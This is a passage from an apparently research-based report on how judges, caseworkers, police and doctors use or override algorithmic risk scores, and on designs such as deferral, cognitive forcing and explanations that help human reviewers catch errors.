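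The stronger judges overrode the tool about as often as the others did, and for defendants with similar records. Experience, political affiliation and a law degree made no clear difference to performance. Only a background in police work predicted it. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group, but with so few judges and so many characteristics to test, that could be a coincidence.

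The groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. For each group, the researchers trained a model to imitate the judges' decisions using only the facts available to the algorithm. The two models performed almost identically. The stronger judges did better than their model and the weaker judges did worse than theirs, so whatever else the weaker judges considered made their decisions worse.

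The report that every judge received contained some of this extra information. The weaker judges were harder on defendants who had an out-of-state address or no telephone number, though neither predicted misconduct particularly well. They were also more willing to release people accused of violence against an adult, or people for whom a pretrial officer had noted a specific danger, although both factors predicted misconduct. In a survey, the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race, and the stronger judges put more on mental health, substance abuse and what a defendant could afford.

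Recent cases also influenced the weaker judges. Occasionally a judge sees a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial for something else. Over the four shifts after such a case, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the stronger judges' rate hardly changed. The case had almost no bearing on the next defendant, and a different judge had usually released the person arrested.

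The stronger judges also set different conditions. They were about 10 points less likely to require money, 13 points more likely to order supervision and 9 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions. If treatment and supervision help people stay out of trouble, some of these judges may have been better at helping defendants than at predicting misconduct, which is what Angelova and colleagues mean by "skill". A court would want to encourage such help too, but it would do so by paying for treatment places rather than by giving good forecasters more freedom to override the algorithm.

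### Why the two studies disagree

The judge in Dane County did better than the tool and most judges in the city did worse, but the studies differ in almost every way that could affect the result.

| | Dane County | Mid-Atlantic city |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Very few | 62 |
| Tool | PSA, built on cases from many places | Built and tested on local cases |
| Decision | Cash bail or a signature bond | Jail or release |
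| Main outcome | Missed hearings, new arrests and violent arrests, each counted separately | Missed hearings and new arrests, counted together |
| Tool's strictness | Its existing cutoffs | Matched to each judge's release rate |
| Relative weight of the two kinds of error | Has to be chosen, and is equal in the overall error rate | Avoided by holding the release rate fixed |

The PSA's strict cutoffs probably matter most. The two results could both be right if the PSA ranks defendants well but recommends cash bail too readily. Raising the cutoff until the PSA recommended cash bail in 25% of cases would test this. Someone who cares far more about preventing new arrests than about avoiding needless bail might prefer the tool with its current cutoffs.

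Another possibility is that Dane County had a good judge. If judges vary as much there as they do in the city, a trial with one or two of them could easily misrepresent the rest.

Working conditions also gave the city's judges little chance to do better than an algorithm. They generally decided from the written report before the hearing began. The defendant then appeared by video from the jail for less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked no questions, so the judges could learn very little that was not on paper. Their results are a good reason to doubt overrides made that quickly, but weaker evidence about a judge who takes time to hear both sides.

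Research on other bail judges also suggests that prediction errors are common, though it is less damning. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues in which judges released defendants with a 75% risk of misconduct almost as often as those with a 48% risk. Rambachan (2024) used the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want, and estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes about risk. The 20% is a minimum, so it does not contradict the 90% in Angelova's study.

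### Overriding is not the same as correcting

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from this research that the evidence from courts "does not suggest over-reliance" and should ease lawyers' fears of automation bias. They point to the frequent overrides, the declining influence of Virginia's tool and the Dane County trial, which found neither improvement nor harm. They also cite a review of 22 studies by Viljoen's team, which found that risk tools led to only small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending. More than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

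They are right that risk tools have not taken over the courts. But frequent overrides are not evidence that judges catch a tool's mistakes, as the city's results confirm. A study could show that judges resist automation bias only by looking at cases where the tool was wrong and the judge had good reason to know it.

The closest thing to such evidence points the other way. For some of the city's defendants, the same report contained a recommendation of release from the tool and a warning from a pretrial officer. The warning was a useful predictor, and the weaker judges gave it less weight than the stronger judges did. That could be automation bias, because the judges had the contrary information in front of them. It could also be ordinary bad judgement, since nobody knows how the same judges would have treated the warning without the tool's recommendation.

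The Dane County result doesn't rule out automation bias either. In the trial's table, judges agreed with the PSA's recommendation 75.5% of the time when they saw it and 70% when they didn't, although Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give 70% as the rate for judges who received it. Seeing the recommendation therefore changed some decisions, and it seems to have changed about as many from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Whether the mistakes were automation bias or reasonable decisions that turned out badly depends on what was in each case file.

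Judges can also follow a tool for reasons unrelated to trust. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) examined bail judges who faced competitive elections. Just before an election, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behaviour returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little throughout. The judges probably did not want to release someone against the tool's advice while voters were watching, since their opinion of the algorithm is unlikely to have risen just before an election and fallen just after it. A researcher who looked only at the weeks before the election might have diagnosed automation bias.

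### Judges who never looked

In Pennsylvania, a sentencing tool had little influence because judges rarely used it. The tool, in use since July 2020, estimates the risk that someone will be convicted again within three years of leaving prison. Pruss interviewed 15 criminal court judges from five counties. Only two said they consulted the tool regularly, and neither could remember a case in which it had affected their decision. The state's sentencing commission, which built the tool, also found no effect in its own data.

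The tool shows judges a small box on the sentencing form instead of a score. The commission removed the most controversial parts of the tool after years of public criticism, much of it about racial bias. The box reads "Additional Information" for people with either a low or a high risk, without showing which, and "NA" for everyone else. "Additional Information" means the judge should consider ordering a background report before passing sentence.

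Most of the judges had settled habits about when to order these reports and no wish to change them. In many counties, the reports contained little that a judge could not learn by talking to the defendant. A report can also take 60 days or more, and a low-risk defendant might have to spend that time in jail. One judge refused to keep someone there for another eight weeks "because some computer program said so".

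Other judges did not know where to find the recommendation on the form, and several asked Pruss to show them. One phoned a supervising judge during the interview because they did not believe their county had such a tool. The commission had planned six months of training, but the pandemic disrupted it. Training may not have helped much anyway, as one judge was attending an online course while talking to Pruss.

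Pruss approached 86 judges, and those who agreed to talk were probably more interested in risk tools than most, so ignorance of the tool may be even more common among the others. Some of the judges who ignored this tool were enthusiastic about a more detailed one that their county already used, so a general dislike of algorithms does not explain why they ignored it. Pruss still calls the result algorithm aversion, but attributes it to how the courts and the commission worked rather than to distrust. This report uses a narrower definition, which excludes judges who never saw the tool's advice.

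These judges were in no danger of automation bias, but they were not checking the tool's suggestions either. If a researcher had counted how often they didn't order a report when the tool suggested one, the count would have looked like evidence of independent judgement. The court's data contain the same entry whether a judge reads the recommendation, compares it with the file and disagrees, or doesn't know that the box exists.

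## What caseworkers, police and officials do with risk scores

Judges are usually free to ignore a risk score. Caseworkers and police officers have managers to answer to, rules to follow and queues of cases to get through, and some must decide within minutes whether a child or a victim of violence needs protection. How frequently staff depart from the tool's output varies between these jobs, from often to almost never.

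### A hotline that showed the wrong scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers on a child protection hotline decide which reports of neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. The tool contains two models, trained on reports from April 2010 to July 2014. One predicts whether the authorities will place the child outside the home, and the other predicts whether someone will report the child again. Both use county records about everyone named in the report, including past child protection cases, benefits, criminal justice and mental health care.

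Each prediction becomes a score from 1 to 20. The call worker sees only the highest score across both models and all the children in the report. If any child scores 18 or more for placement, the tool marks the report as a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

For a time, a technical fault made some database queries return zeros, so a parent with a long history could appear to have none. The county later recalculated the scores from the correct data. This let De-Arteaga and colleagues compare the score each worker saw with the score the tool should have shown, in 11,802 reports where the worker had a choice. Most differences were small.

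Among reports with the same displayed score, the rate at which workers investigated varied with the correct score, so they were not simply following the screen. When the display showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the reports whose correct score was higher, but about 30% of the others. More than half of the investigations in the underestimated group led the county to offer services to the family, compared with 15% in the rest. Workers also investigated 66% of all reports with a mandatory flag, but 57% of those flagged by mistake.

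The workers had several ways to notice that something was missing. They had heard the call and could open the county's records, where the correct history still appeared. Many had done the job for years without a score. The tool did not show them its inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that a list of inputs might have exposed the fault, but might also have persuaded workers that they didn't need to open the records.

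A worker who never looked at the score would also pass this test, so the researchers compared decisions before and after the tool arrived. Workers still investigated about 45% of reports, but they chose different ones. Among reports that deserved a mandatory flag, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%, so they were using the tool, though they did not always follow it.

The same team published a more cautious follow-up, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022). They could partly predict which scores the fault would distort, so the errors were not random. Families whose scores were too low may have been in more danger in ways that neither score captured. Workers might then have reacted to a serious allegation without realising that the score was wrong. This weakens the claim that workers detected the errors, but they still avoided many omission errors by using other information.

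The evidence on commission errors is less reassuring. The fault wrongly added a mandatory flag to 41 reports. Workers investigated these more often than similar reports without a flag, and the investigations led to services less often. With so few cases, the difference did not meet the researchers' standard for statistical significance.

This is compatible with the earlier finding that workers resisted wrong flags more than right ones. Suppose they would investigate 45 of every 100 such reports without a flag, 57 with a wrong flag and about 66 with a right one. They would be telling wrong flags from right ones to some extent, but every 100 wrong flags would still cause 12 extra investigations.

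Both studies also treat the recalculated score as correct, when it is only what the model would have predicted from accurate data. The workers were able to make up for missing records, but evidence from the fault can't show whether they could tell when the model itself was misleading, for example because of the outcome it was trained on.

People may also resist errors in one direction only. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing human mistakes. For violent offences, the judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient and discount those that were mistakenly harsh.

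### Racial gaps with and without the workers

Fogliato and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if the tool had chosen which cases to investigate, starting with the highest scores and stopping at the workers' overall investigation rate.

| Who decides | Share investigated, reports involving a Black child | Share investigated, other reports | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 68% | 59% | 9 points |
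| Workers with the tool | 62% | 53% | 9 points |
| Tool alone | 66% | 51% | 15 points |

The workers' decisions had a smaller racial gap than the tool's alone would have had, but the gap was no smaller than before the tool arrived. They achieved this by considering things other than the score, not by overriding the tool more often for one race. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) describes a worker who checked criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse, and thought that a prison term ten years ago had no bearing on the present. The tool uses criminal justice records, which partly reflect where police patrol.

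In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) found a similar difference when they counted individual children. They estimate that the tool alone would have sent investigators to 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, while workers using it chose to investigate 50.2% and 43.1%. This comparison is a little unfair to the tool, because the rule they tested would investigate 58% of all children, well above the workers' rate. The gap in the table does not have this problem.

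The analysis by Stapleton and colleagues also shows that conclusions about accuracy can change with the data. In their original paper, the tool alone was more accurate than the workers, at 51.0% against 46.5%. After the county sent them a better dataset, the tool's accuracy was 48.4% and the workers' was 50.4%. The researchers no longer think the data can show which is more accurate, but their finding about race hardly changed.

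A county that already employs call workers may care more about whether the tool widened or narrowed the existing racial gap in their decisions. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) studied this in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, using reports from 2010 to 2020. Before the tool, workers were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a white child. The tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points. It also reduced the gap in removals from home within three months by 1.7 points, or about half.

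Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped develop the tool, so an independent replication would be useful. Fogliato's team saw no such narrowing, but they had only three years of data and their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a change of this size. Rittenhouse and colleagues found the effect mainly among high-risk reports, where the tool makes investigation the default. This fits De-Arteaga's data, in which investigations of reports that deserved a mandatory flag rose slightly more for white children than for Black children when workers began using the tool. A tool with a wide racial gap of its own can therefore still narrow the gap in human decisions if it makes workers treat the riskiest families more alike.

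A smaller gap would be a poor result if it left more children in danger. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that false positives and false negatives both fell for both races. But they had to define these errors by whether a child was later removed, which the agency also decides.

### A trial that followed children to hospital

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills tested a related tool in a large Colorado county using hospital records, a measure that a child protection agency does not control. Between November 2020 and March 2022, teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. The researchers randomly chose which families' risk scores the teams could see. The study included 4,681 children, and a family kept its assignment if someone reported it again.

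The teams looked up the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could. The table shows what happened to the children starting 30 days after the first report.

| Outcome | Score hidden | Score available | Chance of a difference this large if the tool had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury-related hospital visits per 100 children | 16.6 | 13.2 | 6.8% |
| Children in the worst 1% for hospital-recorded harm | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
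| Combined index of harm | 0 (the baseline) | 0.05 standard deviations lower | 4.6% |

The researchers had not planned the comparison in the middle row. They also detected no change in how often people reported the children again or the authorities removed them, but the trial was too small to detect even a fairly large change in removals.

The teams did not achieve this by following the scores. They investigated about 30% of children with or without the tool, and they were no more likely to investigate children with high scores when they could see the scores. But they seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores. With the tool, investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%. Hospital records also later showed fewer signs of harm among the children the teams decided not to investigate.

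Grimon and Mills think the tool let the teams concentrate on what it left out. The tool summarised years of family history but did not use the new allegation, which the teams had just heard read aloud. With the tool, their notes more often mentioned brothers, sisters and custody, or used words such as "new" and "prior", but the differences were only about four percentage points. The explanation makes sense, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that children did better, and even that finding would benefit from a second trial.

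The paper's claim that people with the tool would outperform the tool alone also needs care. State law did not allow the tool to decide alone, so the researchers estimated its results under assumptions that favoured it. Children did better under teams with the tool than under the tool alone by this estimate, but the difference was well within the margin of error. The results on race are also tentative. Without the tool, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children, and with it the gap almost disappeared. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23.

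*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of such meetings, covering 207 reports in Douglas County, Colorado. A similar tool was new there, and the county had randomly given some teams access to it. The study found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores and largely ignored those in the middle. When a score disagreed with their own view, they tended to say that the tool relied too much on old history or lacked context.

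That criticism of the tool is accurate, but workers can also use it to dismiss any score they dislike. A score can directly improve a decision only when it differs from the worker's own judgment, and workers discounted those scores. The transcripts don't include what later happened to the children, so they can't show how often the workers were right.

### Tools that staff rarely contradict

In Spain, when a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, a police officer asks her a set of questions and enters the answers into a system called VioGén. The software rates her risk on five levels, from negligible to extreme. According to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), women with low ratings mainly get follow-up calls, while those at extreme risk can get round-the-clock police protection. The police use VioGén everywhere in Spain except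 Catalonia and the Basque Country.

Spanish police officers keep the automatic result of the VioGén risk assessment in 95% of cases, according to Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms from outside, concludes that the decision is "being left to an algorithm". Spain's interior ministry dismissed the audit because it rested on only 31 interviews, when police had carried out more than five million assessments, elDiario.es reported in an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database. That is a fair objection to the audit's finding that 80% of interviewed women reported problems with the system, but AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces the 95% figure to a 2014 study, so its main weakness is its age. The figure also predates the major overhaul of the system that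 the government announced in January 2025, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

Staff in Catalonia's prisons seem to accept RisCanvi's result by default in most cases, according to Eticas' *RisCanvi, an algorithm to predict whether a prisoner will commit a violent offense if temporarily released from jail*. "Most" is imprecise, and staff could still disagree with the tool fairly often. Carlos Castillo Ocaranza, who has studied RisCanvi for years, suggests that staff accept its results because it is about as accurate as human experts and prison officials think well of it.

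Staff in Poland's job centres had a low opinion of the tool they used to profile unemployed people. According to GISWatch, between 2014 and 2019 staff interviewed unemployed people at a computer, and the system gave each answer 0 to 8 points. The total put the person in one of three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. HIIG reports that about 2% of people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third, and that the rules made it difficult to change someone's profile. In the government's evaluation, 44% of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*.

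When the Polish staff left a profile unchanged, they were following a rule, which is hardly evidence that they trusted the profile. Following the rule could still lead to commission errors as defined earlier, but persuading staff to be more sceptical would not have helped, because they already were.

### What an override rate can and cannot show

Police officers who change the result in 50 of 1,000 assessments may have corrected every mistake if the tool put 50 women at the wrong level, but at most a quarter of the mistakes if it put 200 at the wrong level. A low override rate therefore limits the share of errors that staff can have corrected, but calculating that limit requires knowing how often the tool is wrong. It can't be calculated from the 95% figure for VioGén, which comes without an error rate.

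AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* cites a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 57% for RisCanvi from an official 2014 report. On those figures, 43 of every 100 prisoners who did not reoffend had a medium or high rating. If staff rarely change ratings, they cannot be correcting many of these errors. But most of the errors become visible only after release, so a prison psychologist who accepts a high rating for someone who later does not reoffend has not necessarily ignored evidence that the rating was wrong.

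Officers, like the judge in Dane County, may also agree with the tool because they would have reached the same conclusion on their own. Without a similar trial of VioGén, nobody can tell how much of the 95% agreement has this explanation.

With VioGén and the Polish tool, the officer or clerk could also influence the result through the answers they entered, which an override rate doesn't measure. An officer who thinks a woman is in danger can record an ambiguous reply as a "yes" and accept the higher rating. The case is then recorded as agreement with the tool, even though the officer's judgement determined the outcome.

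AlgorithmWatch says police can raise VioGén's rating if they see more danger. If they can't also lower it, an officer who thinks the rating is too high has to leave it unchanged, and the case counts towards the 95%.

None of this shows that Spanish officers exercise careful judgement. Juan José López-Ossorio, a psychologist who has long been in charge of VioGén, told ABC News that officers with a lot of experience of the tool tend to trust it. He sees it as a way to reduce bias in officers' own judgement, so he would not want them to override it often. Deference, a good tool and officers adjusting the answers could each help explain the 95%. Someone would have to compare the officers' own ratings with the tool's to find out which matters most.

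An override rate also leaves out people who have no current score for staff to accept or reject. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that 7,302 prisoners were involved in violent incidents in Catalan prisons between 2017 and 2022. Of these, 5,785 had no valid RisCanvi assessment at the time, because staff had not done one or the last one had expired after six months.

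### Why the settings differ

Five differences might explain why hotline workers depart from their tools more than Spanish police do. The evidence for them varies.

| Difference | What happens in these settings | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Independent information | Hotline workers hear an allegation that the Colorado model does not use. Spanish police supply the answers that produce the rating. | Good reasons and consistent field results, but no direct test |
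| Time per case | Colorado teams spent under 15 minutes on almost three-quarters of reports. | Some laboratory evidence, weak field evidence |
| Approval or a written reason | Allegheny requires a supervisor's approval to close the highest-scoring reports. Colorado had no such rule. | The best supported |
| Blame for errors | Staff in all these jobs risk blame if someone they did not protect is hurt. | Plausible |
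| Feedback on results | Allegheny's call workers did not learn what happened to the families. | Plausible for predictions, but not needed to catch missing records |

Both American tools rank children from 1 to 20, and some of the same researchers developed them. In Allegheny, where the highest scores triggered a default, workers investigated more of the reports with those scores, but in Colorado, where the score came with no recommendation, they did not. Hausman's 2025 study of immigration officers, described earlier, similarly found that releases halved when the software stopped recommending them. The counties differ in other respects, and in Colorado a team decides instead of one worker. Still, all three cases suggest that rules attached to a score change decisions more than the score does.

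Such a rule does not necessarily make decisions worse. After Allegheny introduced its tool, the extra investigations of high-scoring families led to services at least as often as investigations of similar families had before. The 41 mistaken flags suggest that the harm comes when the tool is wrong. Even then, workers closed many of the reports despite the approval requirement.

Independent information matters because a reviewer who has only the model's inputs has little basis for correcting its output. The Colorado agency kept the new allegation out of the model partly to remind workers that their own expertise counted. But nobody has compared reviewers using the same tool with and without independent information. The bail judges in the previous section also show that extra information can make decisions worse if people give weight to the wrong parts of it.

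The evidence on time is harder to interpret. Almost all of the Colorado tool's benefit occurred in reports that teams discussed for at least 15 minutes, but these were also the more complicated reports, where help with the family's history would be most useful. In Spain, officers raise the risk rating even less often when they feel overworked, according to a summary of Eticas' findings in the AI Incident Database. That fits the laboratory finding that pathologists gave an AI more weight when they were rushed, though overworked officers may also put less effort into every part of the assessment.

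Fear of blame could lead staff to override a risk score or to follow it. A Spanish officer might raise every doubtful rating in case the woman is later killed, or leave the rating alone so that part of the blame falls on the software. Because fear of blame could produce both results, it can't explain the difference between the settings until someone measures whom officers expect their superiors to blame. The election study of bail judges, described earlier, is better evidence that public scrutiny matters, but those judges could lose their jobs at the next election.

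The most surprising Allegheny result is that call workers compensated for the missing records without feedback. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that the workers never learned what became of the families, whether or not they sent an investigator. They could still compensate because the relevant facts were in the file or the call. Feedback would matter more for a different kind of mistake. A worker who discounts old prison sentences in every case can't find out whether they are irrelevant without knowing which children later came to harm.

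## Designing a review that catches errors

Allegheny's call workers could make up for missing data partly because the county let them open the original records. An organisation makes many such choices when it sets up a review, starting with which cases to send to its staff, and these choices affect which errors the staff can catch.

### Which cases people should see

Checking every case leaves none unreviewed, but each gets less attention. A reviewer with 2,000 minutes a month can give 1,000 cases two minutes each or 200 cases ten minutes each. Someone who reviews all the output of a tool that is right 95% of the time is also looking for errors in only 5% of cases. People miss more targets when targets make up no more than about 10% of the items they search, as Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) explain in *Too Much of the Same*, citing studies of airport security and breast cancer screening.

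*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of research on running AI systems, favours selective oversight but doesn't settle which cases people should see first. The usual answer is the cases that software flags as doubtful. But *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, points out that even competent reviewers can't correct an output that never reaches them.

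*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated two ways of reviewing cases in SNAP, the US food assistance programme. Staff either checked only the cases an AI flagged, or also did ordinary checks on the others. The table shows how many jurisdictions would meet a target for payment errors under each method.

| Assumption | Flagged cases only | Flagged cases plus ordinary checks |
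|---|---|---|
| The AI finds every error of the types it can detect | 21 | 27 |
| The AI finds fewer of them | 17 | 25 |
| Staff correct fewer of the errors it flags | 17 | 24 |

Even when the AI caught every error it was able to detect, a gap of six jurisdictions remained, because it could not detect some types of error at all. These results are simulated, but the reasoning applies to any flagging system. Randomly checking unflagged cases also gives an estimate of how many errors the flags miss. If staff check a random 100 of 800 unflagged cases and find 4 errors, the 800 probably contain about 32.

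How many cases people need to review depends on how well the system's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. People had to review 29.6% of one system's cases and 39.2% of the other's to reach the same 76% reliability. A buyer comparing only accuracy would have missed that the second system needed about a third more staff time.

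### Dividing the cases between people and the machine

An organisation can also let a model decide some cases alone and have people decide the rest. *Learning to defer* means training the model to hand over the cases that people judge better than it does. If an agency has 1,000 benefit claims and enough staff to decide 200 of them, the model should hand over the 200 where staff are likely to improve most on its decisions.

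| Type of claim | Number | Model is right | Caseworkers are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried applicant | 700 | 95% | 90% |
| Self-employed applicant | 200 | 65% | 80% |
| Income from abroad | 100 | 60% | 55% |

The model alone would decide 855 claims correctly. If caseworkers decide the 200 claims on which the model's confidence is lowest, they get all 100 claims with income from abroad and 100 of the 200 claims from self-employed people, and the total rises to 865. If they decide all 200 self-employed claims instead, the total is 885. Claims with foreign income are the hardest for both the model and the caseworkers, and the caseworkers' time does more good on self-employed claims.

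Even with the better split, 40 of the 100 people with foreign income get a wrong decision that no caseworker looked at. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists unequal error rates between groups and unclear accountability among the risks of such systems. The method it studies also needs past cases where both the right answer and the reviewers' decisions are on record, and a court can't supply the right answers for defendants it jailed.

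Much of the research assumes that a system's users will be the same people whose decisions trained it, according to *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025). But staff leave, and those who stay get tired. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes a model that tracks a person's recent accuracy and adjusts which cases it hands over to them. This improved the combined results of the person and the model in tasks such as chest X-ray diagnosis.

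Deferral can also make people less accurate by changing the mix of cases they see. Pesenti and colleagues tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, where only about 3% of the training images showed the condition of interest. When the methods deferred about 10% of all cases to doctors, they deferred 38 to 48% of the cases with the condition. A hospital may want this, but it means the condition is overrepresented in the images doctors review.

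Pesenti and colleagues tested whether an uneven mix of cases affects accuracy by asking 226 people to classify 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not. Participants correctly classified 72% of the smooth images when half the images were smooth, but only 62% when 90% were. Images that were not smooth showed the same pattern. This is probably because people expect a fairly even mix and start to doubt themselves after a long run of identical answers. The researchers suggest warning reviewers that the mix may be uneven, which would take little effort but is untested.

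### Making reviewers think first

The organisation has to decide when to show a reviewer the machine's output. *Cognitive forcing* is a design that makes reviewers think for themselves, for example by having them record their own judgment before they see the output. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) reported a hopeful early result in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, but in a quarter of the questions it missed the right ingredient.

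Some participants immediately saw the suggestion with an explanation. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw it. The table shows how often participants identified the right ingredient.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of right answers, although people with no AI still did much better on those questions. Overall accuracy did not change significantly. Judging from the averages, forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, which offset most of the gain. Forcing is therefore most useful where following a wrong output does more harm than rejecting a right one.

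Participants who did better when the AI's suggestions were wrong also tended to like and trust the system less. An organisation that chooses a design by staff preference may pick the one that catches the fewest errors.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) reports a later experiment in which 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. That task is much closer to bail or child protection decisions than choosing ingredients is.

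### Doctors and a failing AI

In November 2026, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues published *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, a trial of what happens when an AI gradually stops working. They describe the 48 participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Another 19 were doctors in training and 11 were more experienced.

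Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers said the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but they had edited its recommendations so that nine of the first ten were right, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

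Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the sound. The other half listened, gave an answer and rated their confidence, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block of ten to 58% in the last. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that oversight could count as successful if people with the AI do better than the AI alone, or if they do no worse than people without it. Oversight failed the first test in the first block, where participants were less accurate than the AI alone. It failed the second test in the other three blocks, where participants were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than people's own first answers.

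In the trial, answering before seeing the AI's recommendation did not help. In the last block, where every recommendation was wrong, participants who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's recommendation first. The pattern of results over the four blocks differed significantly between the groups, but the gap in the last block alone could be due to chance (p is about 0.09, calculated from the published averages). The trial is therefore weak evidence that answering first does harm.

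Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

Participants' first answers stayed about equally accurate throughout, but their confidence in those answers fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. They seem to have wrongly doubted themselves instead of the AI. Even so, switching to the AI's answer was a sensible response to a false accuracy figure. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time and believes that the AI is right 96% of the time. If their errors are independent, the doctor should expect the AI to be right in six out of seven disagreements (0.96 × 0.20 against 0.04 × 0.80).

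Cognitive forcing can make reviewers look at the evidence, but when they disagree with the machine, they still have to decide whether to trust its judgment or their own. In Buçinca's experiment, they could often settle the disagreement by looking at the plate of food again, but a faint heart murmur is harder to be sure about.

Recording reviewers' first answers is still worthwhile because someone who looks at them together can detect a failure that individual reviewers miss. The doctor in the example would disagree about 22% of the time with an AI that was 96% accurate, but 80% of the time with one that was always wrong. A hospital could see that increase without knowing who was right. Schlicker and colleagues similarly argue that hospitals and developers, using tools that monitor many cases, are better placed than busy doctors to detect malfunctions.

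The trial may exaggerate the problem in practice, because participants had no patient to examine and the AI failed unusually fast. It may also understate the problem, because participants had none of the fatigue and interruptions of a ward.

### Explanations that make checking easier

Explanations should help reviewers notice bad reasoning, but only if reviewers examine them. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people often take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations, and that people defer more when an output is hard to verify.

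Explanations can help when checking the output is easier than doing the task. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues showed this in five experiments with 731 online participants (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2022). Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was usually right. Some also saw the AI's route highlighted, and that route went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

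In small and medium mazes, highlighting the route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the highlighted route accepted fewer wrong exits. Solving a maze that size takes a long time, but anyone can quickly follow a line and see whether it crosses a wall. When the researchers replaced the line with written directions, such as "left, up, right", people accepted wrong exits about as often as with no explanation. When they coloured the part of the route after the wall blue, nobody accepted a wrong exit, though only 15 people saw that version.

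Most explanations of risk scores don't make errors easy to spot. A chart can accurately show that a defendant's age and past convictions raised the score, even if the score is badly wrong for that defendant. The Public Safety Assessment's list of nine answers is more useful because a judge can check it against the record. An agency could make this quicker by linking each answer to its source document. For example, clicking on "missed hearing" could open the page showing that the defendant was in jail that day.

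Reviewers also need to know what to look for. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and were confident while missing hidden defects. They had run generic checks instead of tests that could expose a particular fault. For a bail tool, "confirm that the defendant was free on the date of each missed hearing" is a better instruction than "check the report for accuracy".

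### Warnings, training and nudges

Telling people that an AI makes mistakes is the easiest measure, and the evidence for it is mixed. For *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) ran three experiments in which people sorted images of invented tissue samples by their dominant colour. An AI advised them but was always wrong about one type of sample, so about 17% of its recommendations were wrong. The table shows how often participants misclassified that type while they had the AI's help.

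| Participants | No warning | With a message about accuracy or error |
|---|---|---|
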